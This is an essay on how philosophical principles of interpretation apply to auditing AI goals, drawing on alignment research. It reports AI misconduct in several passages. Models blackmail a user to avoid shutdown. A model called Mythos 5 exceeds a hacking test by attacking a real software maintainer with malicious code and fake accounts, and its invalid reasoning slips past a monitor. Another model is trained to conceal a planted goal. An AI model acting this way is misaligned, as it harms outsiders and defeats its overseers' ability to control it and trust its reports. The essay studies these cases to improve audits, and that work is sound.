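| Prime lengths for all files (harmful, alien) | Counts against it | Counts against it | Counts against it | Allows it |

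Under crude charity, interpreters ascribe their own desires, so the verdicts depend on who is interpreting. The table assumes a well-meaning auditor, but one who enjoyed humiliating colleagues would readily ascribe that goal. The principle of humanity allows that goal whoever the auditor is, because people are often spiteful. Rationalization allows all four goals because the interpreter can always add beliefs that make the edits a sensible way to pursue them, just as opposite goals can fit the same behaviour. Lewis's presumption about basic desires, which makes a craving for a saucer of mud unintelligible, counts against the two alien goals but not against spite.

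Researchers have found plenty of conduct that belongs in the second row. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments. In their earlier scenarios, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. We can understand all of this by thinking about people, so an interpreter who follows Humanity has no reason to explain it away, although one who follows crude charity does.

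### Whether training produces alien goals

The worry about alien goals can be put as an argument:

- Training can give a system alien goals.
- Humanity and Lewis's presumptions count against ascribing alien goals.
- So interpreters who use them will miss alien goals that are really there.

With "harmful" in place of "alien", the same argument applies to crude charity.

People often support the claim about training with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superb planner could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi forever.

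This seems to conflict with Lewis, since counting sand for its own sake is about as hard to understand as craving mud. Bostrom considered a similar difficulty, raised by Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, a preference Parfit thought irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires.

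Lewis can also accept the sand-counter, because fit with behaviour takes priority over the presumptions about content. Suppose a machine gives up money to count sand, stops counting only when a pause will let it count more later, and would do the same whatever evidence it received. Then an interpretation on which it really wants money doesn't fit. If no other human-like goal fits either, the presumptions give no reason to reject the sand-counting goal. Lewis and Bostrom disagree only about a machine whose behaviour fits a human-like goal as well as it fits an alien one.

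The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, but developers don't pick minds at random. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in the 2008 blog post *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* that human minds take up a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. That is a reason not to assume that an AI will be like us, but we can't infer from it what a particular kind of training will produce.

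Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism* is more useful here. Some biologists used to think that animals would evolve to have fewer young when food was short, for the good of the group. Michael Wade tested a similar idea by repeatedly breeding flour beetles from the groups with the smallest populations, and the beetles came to eat more of one another's eggs and larvae. Yudkowsky argues that we predict what a process will produce by looking for a solution ourselves, and that we unknowingly pass over solutions we would find repellent. This is a problem for Grandy's method of using ourselves as the model, because an interpreter can't weigh a hypothesis that never occurs to them.

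Training can produce a goal that nobody intended, as Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in a 2022 experiment. They trained a network to play a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. Anyone watching would have said that the network wanted the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. In another of their games, the network had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests brought a reward. Keys were scarce during training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the network collected more than it could use.

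If we take these networks to have goals at all, the goals look alien, since running to the right for its own sake is a strange thing to want. But the mistake about the coin came from assuming that a system wants whatever earned it a reward, not from Humanity. Someone could keep the original interpretation by saying that the network wanted the coin and expected it at the end of the level whatever the screen showed. Langosco and colleagues found that the network missed the coin much less often when even a small share of the training levels had the coin in a random place. So a little variety in training can change which goal a network appears to learn, but this doesn't establish what the first network wanted.

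Language models have a different history, which gives some support to Humanity. Anthropic has proposed a "persona selection model", on which pretraining teaches a language model to simulate a huge range of characters, real and fictional, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. If that is right, the assistant's goals should mostly be of kinds found in human writing, though these include the harmful goals of many villains. But this may become less true as developers do more reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards. In the online discussion of *the persona selection model*, this is an open question, as is how anyone would notice an agent that was no longer much like a persona.

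It is therefore plausible that training can produce alien goals, and small networks provide examples of something like this. But it is much less certain that training often produces such goals in language models.

### Whether the presumptions make us miss them

An auditor can presume that an alien goal is unlikely and still find it. Suppose the auditor initially gives the goal a probability of 1 in 1,000. A test then produces a result that is 100 times as likely if the system has the goal as if it doesn't, which raises the probability to about 9%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises it to about 91%. An auditor who had started at 1 in 10 would have reached 92% after the first result. In this invented case, the auditor with the stronger presumption needs one more test to reach about the same confidence.

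This drawback is tolerable if tests are easy to run, but serious if the system will soon be running a power station. The argument also depends on the auditor having given the alien goal some probability to begin with. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, and an auditor who never thinks of a goal is unlikely to design a test that would reveal it.

Lewis's presumptions, however, help determine which interpretation is correct; he didn't propose them as starting probabilities for an auditor. They do this mainly by deciding between interpretations that fit the system's behavior equally well, whatever evidence it receives. If a harmless goal and an alien one tie in this way, the system will act the same on either interpretation, so an auditor who picks the harmless one will make no false predictions about what it does.

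The danger comes when interpretations fit the evidence collected so far equally well, but further evidence could distinguish them. Suppose the coding agent has worked on only one project, where making file lengths prime also happened to tidy the files. A wish to help and a wish for prime lengths would both fit everything it had done. But they would lead to different behavior in a project where the tidiest file has 100 characters, which is not a prime number. Nothing in Lewis's theory allows an auditor to skip that project because helpfulness is easier to understand. An auditor who did so would be treating a rule about what constitutes a desire as a rule about what counts as evidence for one.

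So the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. Interpreters who use the principles as starting assumptions will need more evidence to recognize an alien goal, and they will miss any that they don't think to test for.

### Auditors who look for a hidden goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a concealed goal in a language model to find out whether auditors could detect it. They trained the model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited flaws that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned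 a general goal of getting high scores from reward models rather than just a list of habits. Further training taught it not to admit that it had this goal.

Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The training data must have helped a great deal, because it contained the invented documents. An auditor of a real system would be unlikely to find the goal written down in the training data.

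The chocolate is like Lewis's saucer of mud. An auditor who notices it could conclude that the model has a basic desire to put chocolate in recipes. Lewis would tell them to presume they have misread the model and to ask what the chocolate is for. That question leads towards the right answer, because the model's actual goal, a good score, is easy to understand. Here the presumption against alien goals would help the auditor by encouraging them to look for the goal that explains the chocolate.

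Later audits relied more on AI. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent investigating the same model found the goal in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many separate investigations. In 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each conceal one of 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattering users or being loyal to a country.

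The behaviors planted in AuditBench's models are things that people do, so even perfect results on it wouldn't show that auditors can find an alien goal. Researchers could plant one, such as a preference for prime file lengths for their own sake, and compare how long auditors take to find it with how long they take to find a secret loyalty. But the researchers would have to think of the goal first, and if one person can think of it, another may be able to guess it.

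### A target that the model called simulated

An incident in July 2026 tested a charitable interpretation of harmful conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only selected organizations can use. In the exercise, the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

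In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas". This suggests a kind interpretation: the model wanted to complete the exercise, mistook the maintainer for part of it, and would not have attacked a real person. Lewis's Charity would favour this interpretation, just as it favours explaining why someone drinks from the bottle of vinegar by a belief that it is cough medicine rather than by a desire to be ill. In August, AISI did not rule this interpretation out. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during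 testing* (2026) reported that the institute was not yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

The kind interpretation, like any other on which the model cares a good deal about real people, predicts that the model will stop if it becomes confident enough that the maintainer is real. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the model values completing the exercise at 10 and harming a real person at −50, and that *r* is its credence that the maintainer is real. An attack that is sure to work is then worth 10 − 50*r* to the model, so it should stop once *r* passes 0.2.

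Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the internet was real. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

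After about four additions, the model more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But its conduct didn't change, and even with all 16 additions it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing to attack as carrying on. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, the model still carried on in three of 25 runs.

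The additions to the summary changed what the model said when asked, and the explicit instruction changed what it did in 22 of the 25 runs, so the model was taking account of the summary while it worked. This weakens one defence of the kind interpretation, that the model didn't believe the additions, although it did notice that parts of the summary contradicted one another. The model responded much more to being told to stop than to being told that someone was real. If its credence while acting was close to what its answers suggest, it gave little weight to harming the maintainer. With *r* at 0.9, for instance, the model should attack only if it gives the harm a weight of less than about 11.

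Anthropic's replays support the kind interpretation for the stage before the attack began. Mythos 5 normally started the attack in 83% of replays. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) gives a range of 0 to 13% for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate for Mythos 5 fell to 13% when researchers first edited its notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model abandoned it in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real.

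The possibility of harm strongly affected whether the model started but had almost no effect on whether it stopped. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and thinks the model's own progress notes led it to believe its approach was sound. An interpreter who ascribes a fixed credence and level of concern to the model will be wrong about either whether it starts or whether it continues.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", which means reasoning towards a conclusion because it is convenient. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it gave invalid reasons more often than any other model they compared, including less capable ones from Anthropic. It treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many programmers use such tools. Sometimes it argued that the environment must be artificial because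 the date was 2026, although that was the correct year. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model reached that conclusion more often as it continued with the task, although the evidence didn't justify the change.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and anyone arguing for that conclusion had little need for bad reasons. A better test would make "simulated" the inconvenient answer, for example by giving the model an exercise in which only a real person is allowed to help it. If the model reasons toward whatever answer is convenient, it should then start to find bad reasons for thinking that people are real.

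Motivated reasoning is a human failing, so this explanation is consistent with Humanity. The researchers think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, and Infobae reports that Anthropic found no sign of the model pursuing goals of its own. The incident is therefore no evidence that Humanity hides alien goals, but it shows how crude charity, or Lewis's Charity applied to a single transcript, can lead us to interpret disregard for a person as an innocent mistake.

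Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, because those models complete more tasks. If so, the bias could exist without a desire to be deceived or any other motive in the ordinary sense. They call their evidence for this indirect, since they had no information about the training.

An automated monitor can make the same mistake as a charitable reader. Anthropic examined a separate set of incidents in September, in which evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. This gave the model a much better excuse for its mistake, but Anthropic still found biased reasoning about whether the internet was real. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the conduct in one of these incidents, because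 the model had justified it with invalid reasoning.

A model's good behavior can also suggest better motives than the model has. The AISI researchers placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5 and several others mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. In the replay of the original incident, GPT-5.5 often continued the attack even though it said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. Both findings are reasons to doubt the charitable interpretation that GPT-5.5 held back because it cared about outsiders.

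### Seeing schemers where there are none

Interpreters can also be too suspicious. In AI safety, scheming means secretly pursuing a goal while pretending to go along with what developers want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) argues that research on scheming risks repeating the mistakes of research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught sign language to apes and reported impressive conversations. Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim hoping to confirm these results, but when he studied the recordings, he found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers or responding to their prompts.

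Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers overstated what the apes could do because they readily attributed human traits to them, relied on anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what would count as language. They see the same habits in work on scheming by AI systems, where a striking transcript may circulate without a comparison that would rule out a more ordinary explanation. In some demonstrations, the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal above everything else, so a model that then deceives someone may simply be following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that AI systems might scheme, but they want researchers to test for it with controls and definite hypotheses.

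The principle of humanity can encourage this error. Schemers are familiar to us from novels and from work, so if a model leaves a fault out of its report, an interpreter who imagines a person in its place will easily suspect a cover-up. The real cause may be a habit left over from training that no person would have. Relying on ourselves as a guide makes alien goals hard to think of, and it can also make us too quick to suspect a human-like plot.

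When hidden goals are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden goal, and a test flags 90% of the models that have one and 10% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 models, the test will flag 90 with a hidden goal and 990 without, so only about 8% of the flagged models have one. These figures are invented, but real searches for misconduct do sometimes find none. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of research sabotage in the four frontier models they tested.

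A suspicious interpretation may also be unfair to GPT-6 Astra in the AISI scenarios. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of its runs. But in 89% of them, it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, which was true because the scenarios were simulated. Unlike Mythos 5 in the original incident, Astra may have correctly believed that nobody would be hurt. Its conduct still broke the limits of the task, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation, since models also say this when it is false. The advice is sensible, but Astra's conduct is better evidence that it ignores limits than that it is willing to harm people.

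Newer Anthropic models are harder to judge. They attacked rarely or never in these scenarios, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, though Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The improvement could come from better values or from better detection of tests, and the AISI researchers say they can't tell which.

Someone who is sure that these models are scheming can treat an attack as proof of bad goals and restraint as proof that the models are hiding them. No behaviour could then count in a model's favour, just as none could count against the option-fatalist's view. The accusation is worth taking seriously only if it makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. If a newer model holds back only because it suspects a test, it should attack more often in scenarios it takes to be ordinary work. Evaluators can check this by making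 the scenarios realistic enough that the newer model is no more suspicious than Mythos 5.

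## How the principles could be revised for trained systems

Charitable and suspicious interpreters of a model often both go wrong by relying on an assumption supported only by experience with people. Philosophers have proposed several changes to the principles of interpretation, mostly to deal with odd cases among humans and imaginary creatures, and some of these changes suit neural networks surprisingly well.

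### The defective calculator

In 1974 Lewis asked what we can learn about Karl's mind from the physical facts about him. In *Philosophical Papers* (1983), he argues that an interpreter should look for the best interpretation of Karl's kind and then apply it to Karl.

Lewis compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. One of its hardware states counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. Suppose a defective 58C can get into this state, but the state doesn't have its usual effects. If we had only this calculator, we would have no reason to say that it was storing the number. Lewis says that it is, because that is what the state is in a 58C. Similarly, Karl believes that he is a fool if he is in the state that amounts to this belief in people generally, even if the belief isn't part of the best interpretation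 of him alone.

An interpreter therefore needs a scheme, a rule that assigns attitudes to the physical states that members of a kind can be in. The best scheme is the one that best fits the principles across all members at all times, including members who might have existed but didn't, so it may fit an individual member such as Karl badly.

Lewis had already used this idea in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). He imagines a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who does not want to be rid of it. He also imagines a Martian who reacts to pain as we do, but whose pain is the inflation of cavities in his feet. Lewis wanted to say that both are in pain, because each is in the state that plays the role of pain in his species.

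But everyone belongs to many populations. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) lists Lewis's four criteria for choosing one. It might be our own, since "pain" is our word, one that the subject belongs to, one in which the subject is not exceptional, or a natural kind such as a species. For a Martian, the Martian population meets every criterion but the first, and Lewis thought that was good enough. For the madman, humanity meets every criterion but the third, because he is exceptional in it.

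### Which kind does a model belong to?

Suppose a company releases a coding model, and hundreds of customers fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. In nearly all the versions, a pattern of activations appears when the code does what the user wanted, and the model then stops editing. The pattern is a good candidate for the belief that the user has what they need. In one version, the fine-tuning has gone wrong, and the pattern appears when a file has a prime number of characters. That version keeps editing until the count is prime.

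What this version believes and wants depends on the kind we choose.

| Kind | Attitudes of the odd version |
|---|---|
| Humans | No verdict, because no human is ever in a network's physical states |
| All language models | No clear verdict, because a pattern that does one thing in this model may do something else, or never occur, in another |
| All models with the same architecture | No clear verdict, because models with the same layout can have very different weights |
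| The original model and its fine-tuned versions | It wants to help, and wrongly believes that it has done so when the length is prime |
| This set of weights | It wants prime lengths, and rightly believes that it has achieved one |
| The character it plays | Whatever would lead such a character to edit files like this, such as a superstition about primes |

Lewis anticipated the difficulty in the second and third rows when he noted that human brains might differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and the ways he might have been. He didn't want to interpret people one at a time on principle, but he was prepared to if the facts required it. Separately trained networks probably do have to be interpreted one at a time.

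His criteria don't settle whether to use the original model's family or the copies of a single set of weights. The odd version belongs to both groups. It is exceptional in its family, as the madman is among humans, but not among its copies. Families of models look like natural kinds because fine-tuning usually leaves most of a network's internal patterns in place, but exact copies of one set of weights are also a natural kind, if anything is.

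Lewis accepted that the subject's attitudes are indeterminate when different kinds give conflicting results and nothing decides between them. He thought we could then ascribe either only what the competing schemes agree on or everything that any of them assigns. For the odd version, the schemes agree on little more than that it is trying to bring something about and believes it has succeeded when the pattern appears.

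An auditor needs to go further. If the auditor reports that the version wants to help but has false beliefs, the company will expect it to change course once a user explains that the code is still broken. If the version instead wants prime lengths, the explanation will make no difference. The narrower kind predicts better here, so it is the better choice for an audit. The wider kind is still a useful source of hypotheses, because researchers who have found a pattern in the original model can check whether it still does the same job in each version.

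Lewis insisted that exceptions must be rare, but even rare exceptions can leave mental states undetermined. In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott imagines six mice with five neurons each. Three have mostly a-type neurons and behave in one way, and three have mostly b-type neurons and behave in another. The obvious scheme assigns one mental state to the first three and a different one to the rest. But if each mental state can have one exception, we can swap a mouse from one group with a mouse from the other, and the new scheme is just as good. Since we could swap any mouse, nothing determines which state any of them is in.

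Something similar could happen with a model that has had millions of conversations. If it attacked someone in one of them, an interpreter could say that it was in its usual well-meaning state, which for once had unusual effects. One exception in millions would hardly affect how well the scheme does overall.

A small population might avoid this, but Elliott points out that limiting the population to actual individuals creates another problem. Suppose Lennie shares a mental state with a few other people, and one of them, Slim, reacts to it oddly. If a scientist secretly cloned Slim a dozen times, Slim's reactions would become the typical ones, and Lennie might no longer count as being in that state. A company could likewise change what one model wants by running more copies of another. Counting merely possible members prevents this but makes the population enormous.

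One solution Elliott considers is to prefer the scheme with the fewest exceptions, but he thinks this creates more problems than it solves. The other is to prefer schemes that group physical states naturally, though he says this has difficulties too. Applied to a network, the second solution would at least stop an interpreter from treating "this pattern, except in Tuesday's conversation" as a single state.

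### The character as a kind

The table's last row offers a way to keep Humanity. The best case for it is *the persona selection model*, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out in February 2026. They distinguish a network from the Assistant, the character whose lines it writes when it talks to users. They think it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as we do to characters in a story, but that it may be a mistake to ascribe them to the network.

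Some of their evidence is that models describe themselves as human when nobody has trained them to. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person and was "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Other evidence comes from inside networks, where researchers have found patterns that respond to flattery or secrecy in ordinary text and that, when amplified, make the Assistant flattering or secretive. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control a model's character traits. If a network builds the Assistant out of what it learned about people, we have some reason to expect the Assistant's beliefs and desires to be connected as a person's are.

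But it is hard to say what a typical Assistant is like. *LLMs roleplay characters* objects that most companies make little effort to give the Assistant a coherent character. They want it to be cheerful, truthful and unwilling to embarrass them, and they leave the network to infer what sort of person would talk like that. We know what normal people are like because we have met many of them, but there is no comparable population of Assistants.

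The network's limitations also affect the character. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong or may not know any better. Marks, Lindsey and Olah give the second kind of explanation for some of the strange mistakes that models make. A network that can't count the letters in "strawberry" can't write a character who counts them correctly. They therefore expect the Assistant's intentions to be human-like, but not always its performance. This is a sensible way to limit Humanity, though an interpreter could use it to excuse any failure. To rule this out, the interpreter would need to show that the network also lacks the ability when it plays other characters.

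A more serious problem is that the system might do things that no character intends. Marks, Lindsey and Olah imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about those up to 2020. Developers train it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, Bob is sincere and Alice never answers, so an interpreter who considers only the characters will find no deception, although the system is withholding what it could have said.

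One of their experiments shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to announce the result of a coin toss. Heads meant the Assistant would get a problem about dice, and tails meant it would have to help with a mass poisoning. The network continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In similar tests before posttraining, the network usually gave each result about a 50% chance. Perhaps the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes, or perhaps the network has acquired preferences of its own. Marks, Lindsey and Olah don't think the result decides between these explanations. Until other evidence does, treating the character as the kind is a reasonable way to interpret conversations, but it may not cover everything the system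 does.

### Charity relative to training

Lewis knew that upbringing can change how Karl forms beliefs and what he values. Karl might have learned, for example, to distrust hasty generalizations or to like raw eel. Lewis wrote that we could build the effects of training into a better version of Charity if we knew from common sense exactly what they were. Since we don't, he left them out and advised interpreters not to apply the principle too strictly.

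Researchers can find out what some kinds of training do to a neural network by training two copies differently and comparing them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah review several surprising results. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The effect largely disappears if the requests in the training examples ask for insecure code. In another case, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to write that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

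Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain these results by supposing that each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. On the strongest version of this view, training changes the probability of each possible character by Bayes' rule:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(example | character)

Suppose a network initially gives a 99% probability to the Assistant being a careful helper and 1% to its being a saboteur. A helper leaves a security hole in code by accident 1% of the time, and a saboteur leaves one 50% of the time. One example with an unrequested hole raises the probability of a saboteur to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. If the user had asked for a hole, both characters would have supplied one, so the probability would have stayed at 1%. These invented numbers show how the same code could teach a network different things, depending on what the user asked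 for.

We can now write a version of Charity that takes training into account:

- training(the system's history) ≈ its inductive method and basic values
- method(its evidence) ≈ its beliefs
- values(its beliefs) ≈ its desires

Lewis required one method and one set of values to work for both Karl and us. The revised principle leaves out our own beliefs and values, and the interpreter ascribes the method and values that a training history like the system's tends to produce. An auditor who knew that a model had learned from hundreds of unrequested security holes would therefore no longer presume that it meant well. The revised principle is hardly charitable, since it concerns what the system probably believes and wants, not what it ought to believe and want.

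Lewis might have rejected training-relative Charity for another reason, since the effects of fine-tuning a model on insecure code are the kind of specialist finding he wanted to keep out of his principles. This is a good objection to making the principle part of the definition of belief, but an auditor can still use it to decide what a particular model probably believes.

A harder problem is that we can't observe what training does to a model's values. When Betley's model wrote that it wanted to harm people, deciding whether it did want this or was playing a villain already required some principle of interpretation. It is safer to record the effects of training as changes in behaviour across many tests, and to treat a change in values as one possible explanation.

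The evidence also has gaps. If posttraining mostly selects from characters and abilities that a network already has, its effects should be fairly predictable from the text the network learned from. Guo and colleagues found some support for this, since models had difficulty learning codes that were rare in that text. But Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities. Even a complete training history may not identify a network's goal. In the game where the coin was always at the right-hand end, a network that had learned to pursue the coin would have had the same training history as one that had learned to run right.

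### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can look for further evidence inside a network. Chalmers says that most theories of what inner states represent use one or both of two principles. According to the information principle, what a state represents depends on what it carries information about. For example, certain neurons represent edges because they fire when edges are in view. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on what it does. If amplifying a pattern makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats.

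Philosophers widely think that neither information nor use is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those but often leaves several interpretations open. Researchers can test both in a network by finding which inputs produce a pattern and then altering that pattern to see what changes.

This can help when the same behavior fits different combinations of belief and desire. Davidson's cook may want to please her guests, or she may want to disgust them and mistake their smiles for disgust. If we found an inner state that normally occurs when people around her are pleased, and that makes her comfort those who aren't, we would have a reason to call it the belief that they are pleased. We could then work out what she wants from what she does in that state.

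But information can't separate things that always occur together. If users always gave good ratings when a model had helped them, a pattern that tracked help during training would have tracked ratings equally well. To distinguish the two, researchers would need cases where users rated unhelpful answers highly or helpful ones badly. Most existing methods also need someone to specify a proposition before looking for it. Chalmers describes a slightly more flexible method by Feng and colleagues, which detects names and countries separately and then matches them. It can detect the proposition that Greg lives in Italy without a probe trained for that sentence, but it still falls far short of finding a goal that nobody has thought of.

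A trained network also may not have individual beliefs to find. Elliott notes that Lewis treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as one state with one complex content, and left open whether that state divides into smaller parts. A researcher who calls one pattern a belief assumes that the state does divide, at least in that network.

Friedman and Duede argue that evidence from inside a network needs behaviour to anchor it, partly because what researchers find depends on what they look for. In the network trained on Othello, looking for black and white squares gives very different results from looking for "mine" and "yours". A probe meant to detect what a model takes to be true might instead detect what most experts believe, since the same sentences would usually pass both tests.

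They also point out that a probe may not distinguish belief from acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman says we accept something when we treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not we believe it. A builder may accept that a floor is unsafe, and stay off it, while thinking it would probably hold. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to change the stakes without changing the evidence and see what the subject does. This may be relevant to Mythos 5, whose behavior looks more like acceptance than belief. As its task went on, it more often described a real programmer as simulated, although the evidence didn't justify the change.

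Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, they realized that prey produce much narrower signals. When they tested narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. For a language model, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and the amount of preceding conversation. The preceding conversation can matter a good deal. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated opinions and choices both changed after the models had read about or debated a subject.

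Friedman and Duede are right that methods for studying a model's internals depend on behavioural evidence, but interpreting behaviour also depends on internal evidence. Suppose one model wants to help, while another wants good ratings and is certain that a hidden rater rewards exactly what helps. No behavioural test can tell them apart, so if anything can, it is evidence from inside the models.

### Knowledge in place of rationality

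Timothy Williamson proposes instead that the best interpretation is the one on which the subject knows as much as possible. This standard handles Grandy's example of Paul and the man with the martini well. If Paul were talking about the philosopher in the garden, his belief would be true by luck, so he wouldn't know it. An interpreter who maximizes knowledge therefore has no reason to prefer that reading.

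Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, defends a variation on this. He thinks the correct interpretation is the one on which the subject has the best dispositions to know. For example, you will learn more about trains from the timetable at the station than from overhearing the staff, even if the timetable is sometimes wrong. So an interpretation on which you believe the timetable is more likely to be correct than one on which you believe what you overhear.

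These standards suit subjects unlike us because they don't presuppose human limits. If a network can multiply nine-digit numbers instantly, Humanity would have us look for a hidden calculator, whereas a knowledge standard lets us credit the network with knowing the answers. But the standards are less helpful with mistakes. When the shop replied that the coat costs £100, its price list had a misprint, so the writer couldn't know the price whether they believed it was £96 or £100. Maximizing knowledge therefore doesn't decide between the two beliefs. Siantonas's standard on its own seems to favour £96, because calculating percentages correctly is a better way to gain knowledge than adding them up, but then the actual reply is hard to explain.

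Language models raise a further problem. Take the model that learned from a popular mistake to expect "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is". The model is badly wrong if the state behind this prediction is about Australia, but right if the state is about what people write. If we interpret the model so as to maximize its knowledge, we will therefore tend to say that it has beliefs about text and not about Australia. That may be correct, but we should test it. If the same state also leads the model to book a flight to Sydney for someone who has a meeting in the capital, the state isn't only about text.

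The main drawback for an auditor is that neither standard covers desires. Siantonas argues that leaving out action doesn't put his theory at a disadvantage, but his subject is what thoughts and words are about. An auditor wants to know what the system is trying to do, and two interpretations can ascribe the same knowledge but opposite goals to it.

### Testing rival readings

An auditor who wants to know why a model reports faults in its own code needs to decide what they are interpreting. For an audit, this should usually be one set of weights with particular instructions and tools. The auditor can begin without deciding whether the model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

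Next they list rival readings, using the model's training as a source. For everything that regularly accompanied high scores, they add a reading on which the model wants that thing for its own sake. Suppose that during training, reports of faults usually helped the user, earned a good rating and contained the word "fault". This gives three readings:

- Reading A: the model wants to help the user.
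- Reading B: it wants a good rating.
- Reading D: it wants its messages to contain the word "fault".

Reading D is alien, and few auditors would think of it by imagining themselves in the model's place. Reading C is Reading B plus certainty about a hidden rater. It also goes on the list, because someone could use it to defend Reading B against any behavioural test.

Then, before running any tests, the auditor writes down, for each reading, how likely the model is to report a fault in each test if that reading is correct. Otherwise they could adjust a reading afterwards to fit any result. The figures here are invented and allow for occasional slips.

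| Intervention | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user says that nobody will rate the work, and reporting takes extra effort | 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| The code has no fault | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| The user promises a rating, but researchers suppress the model's representation of being rated | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |

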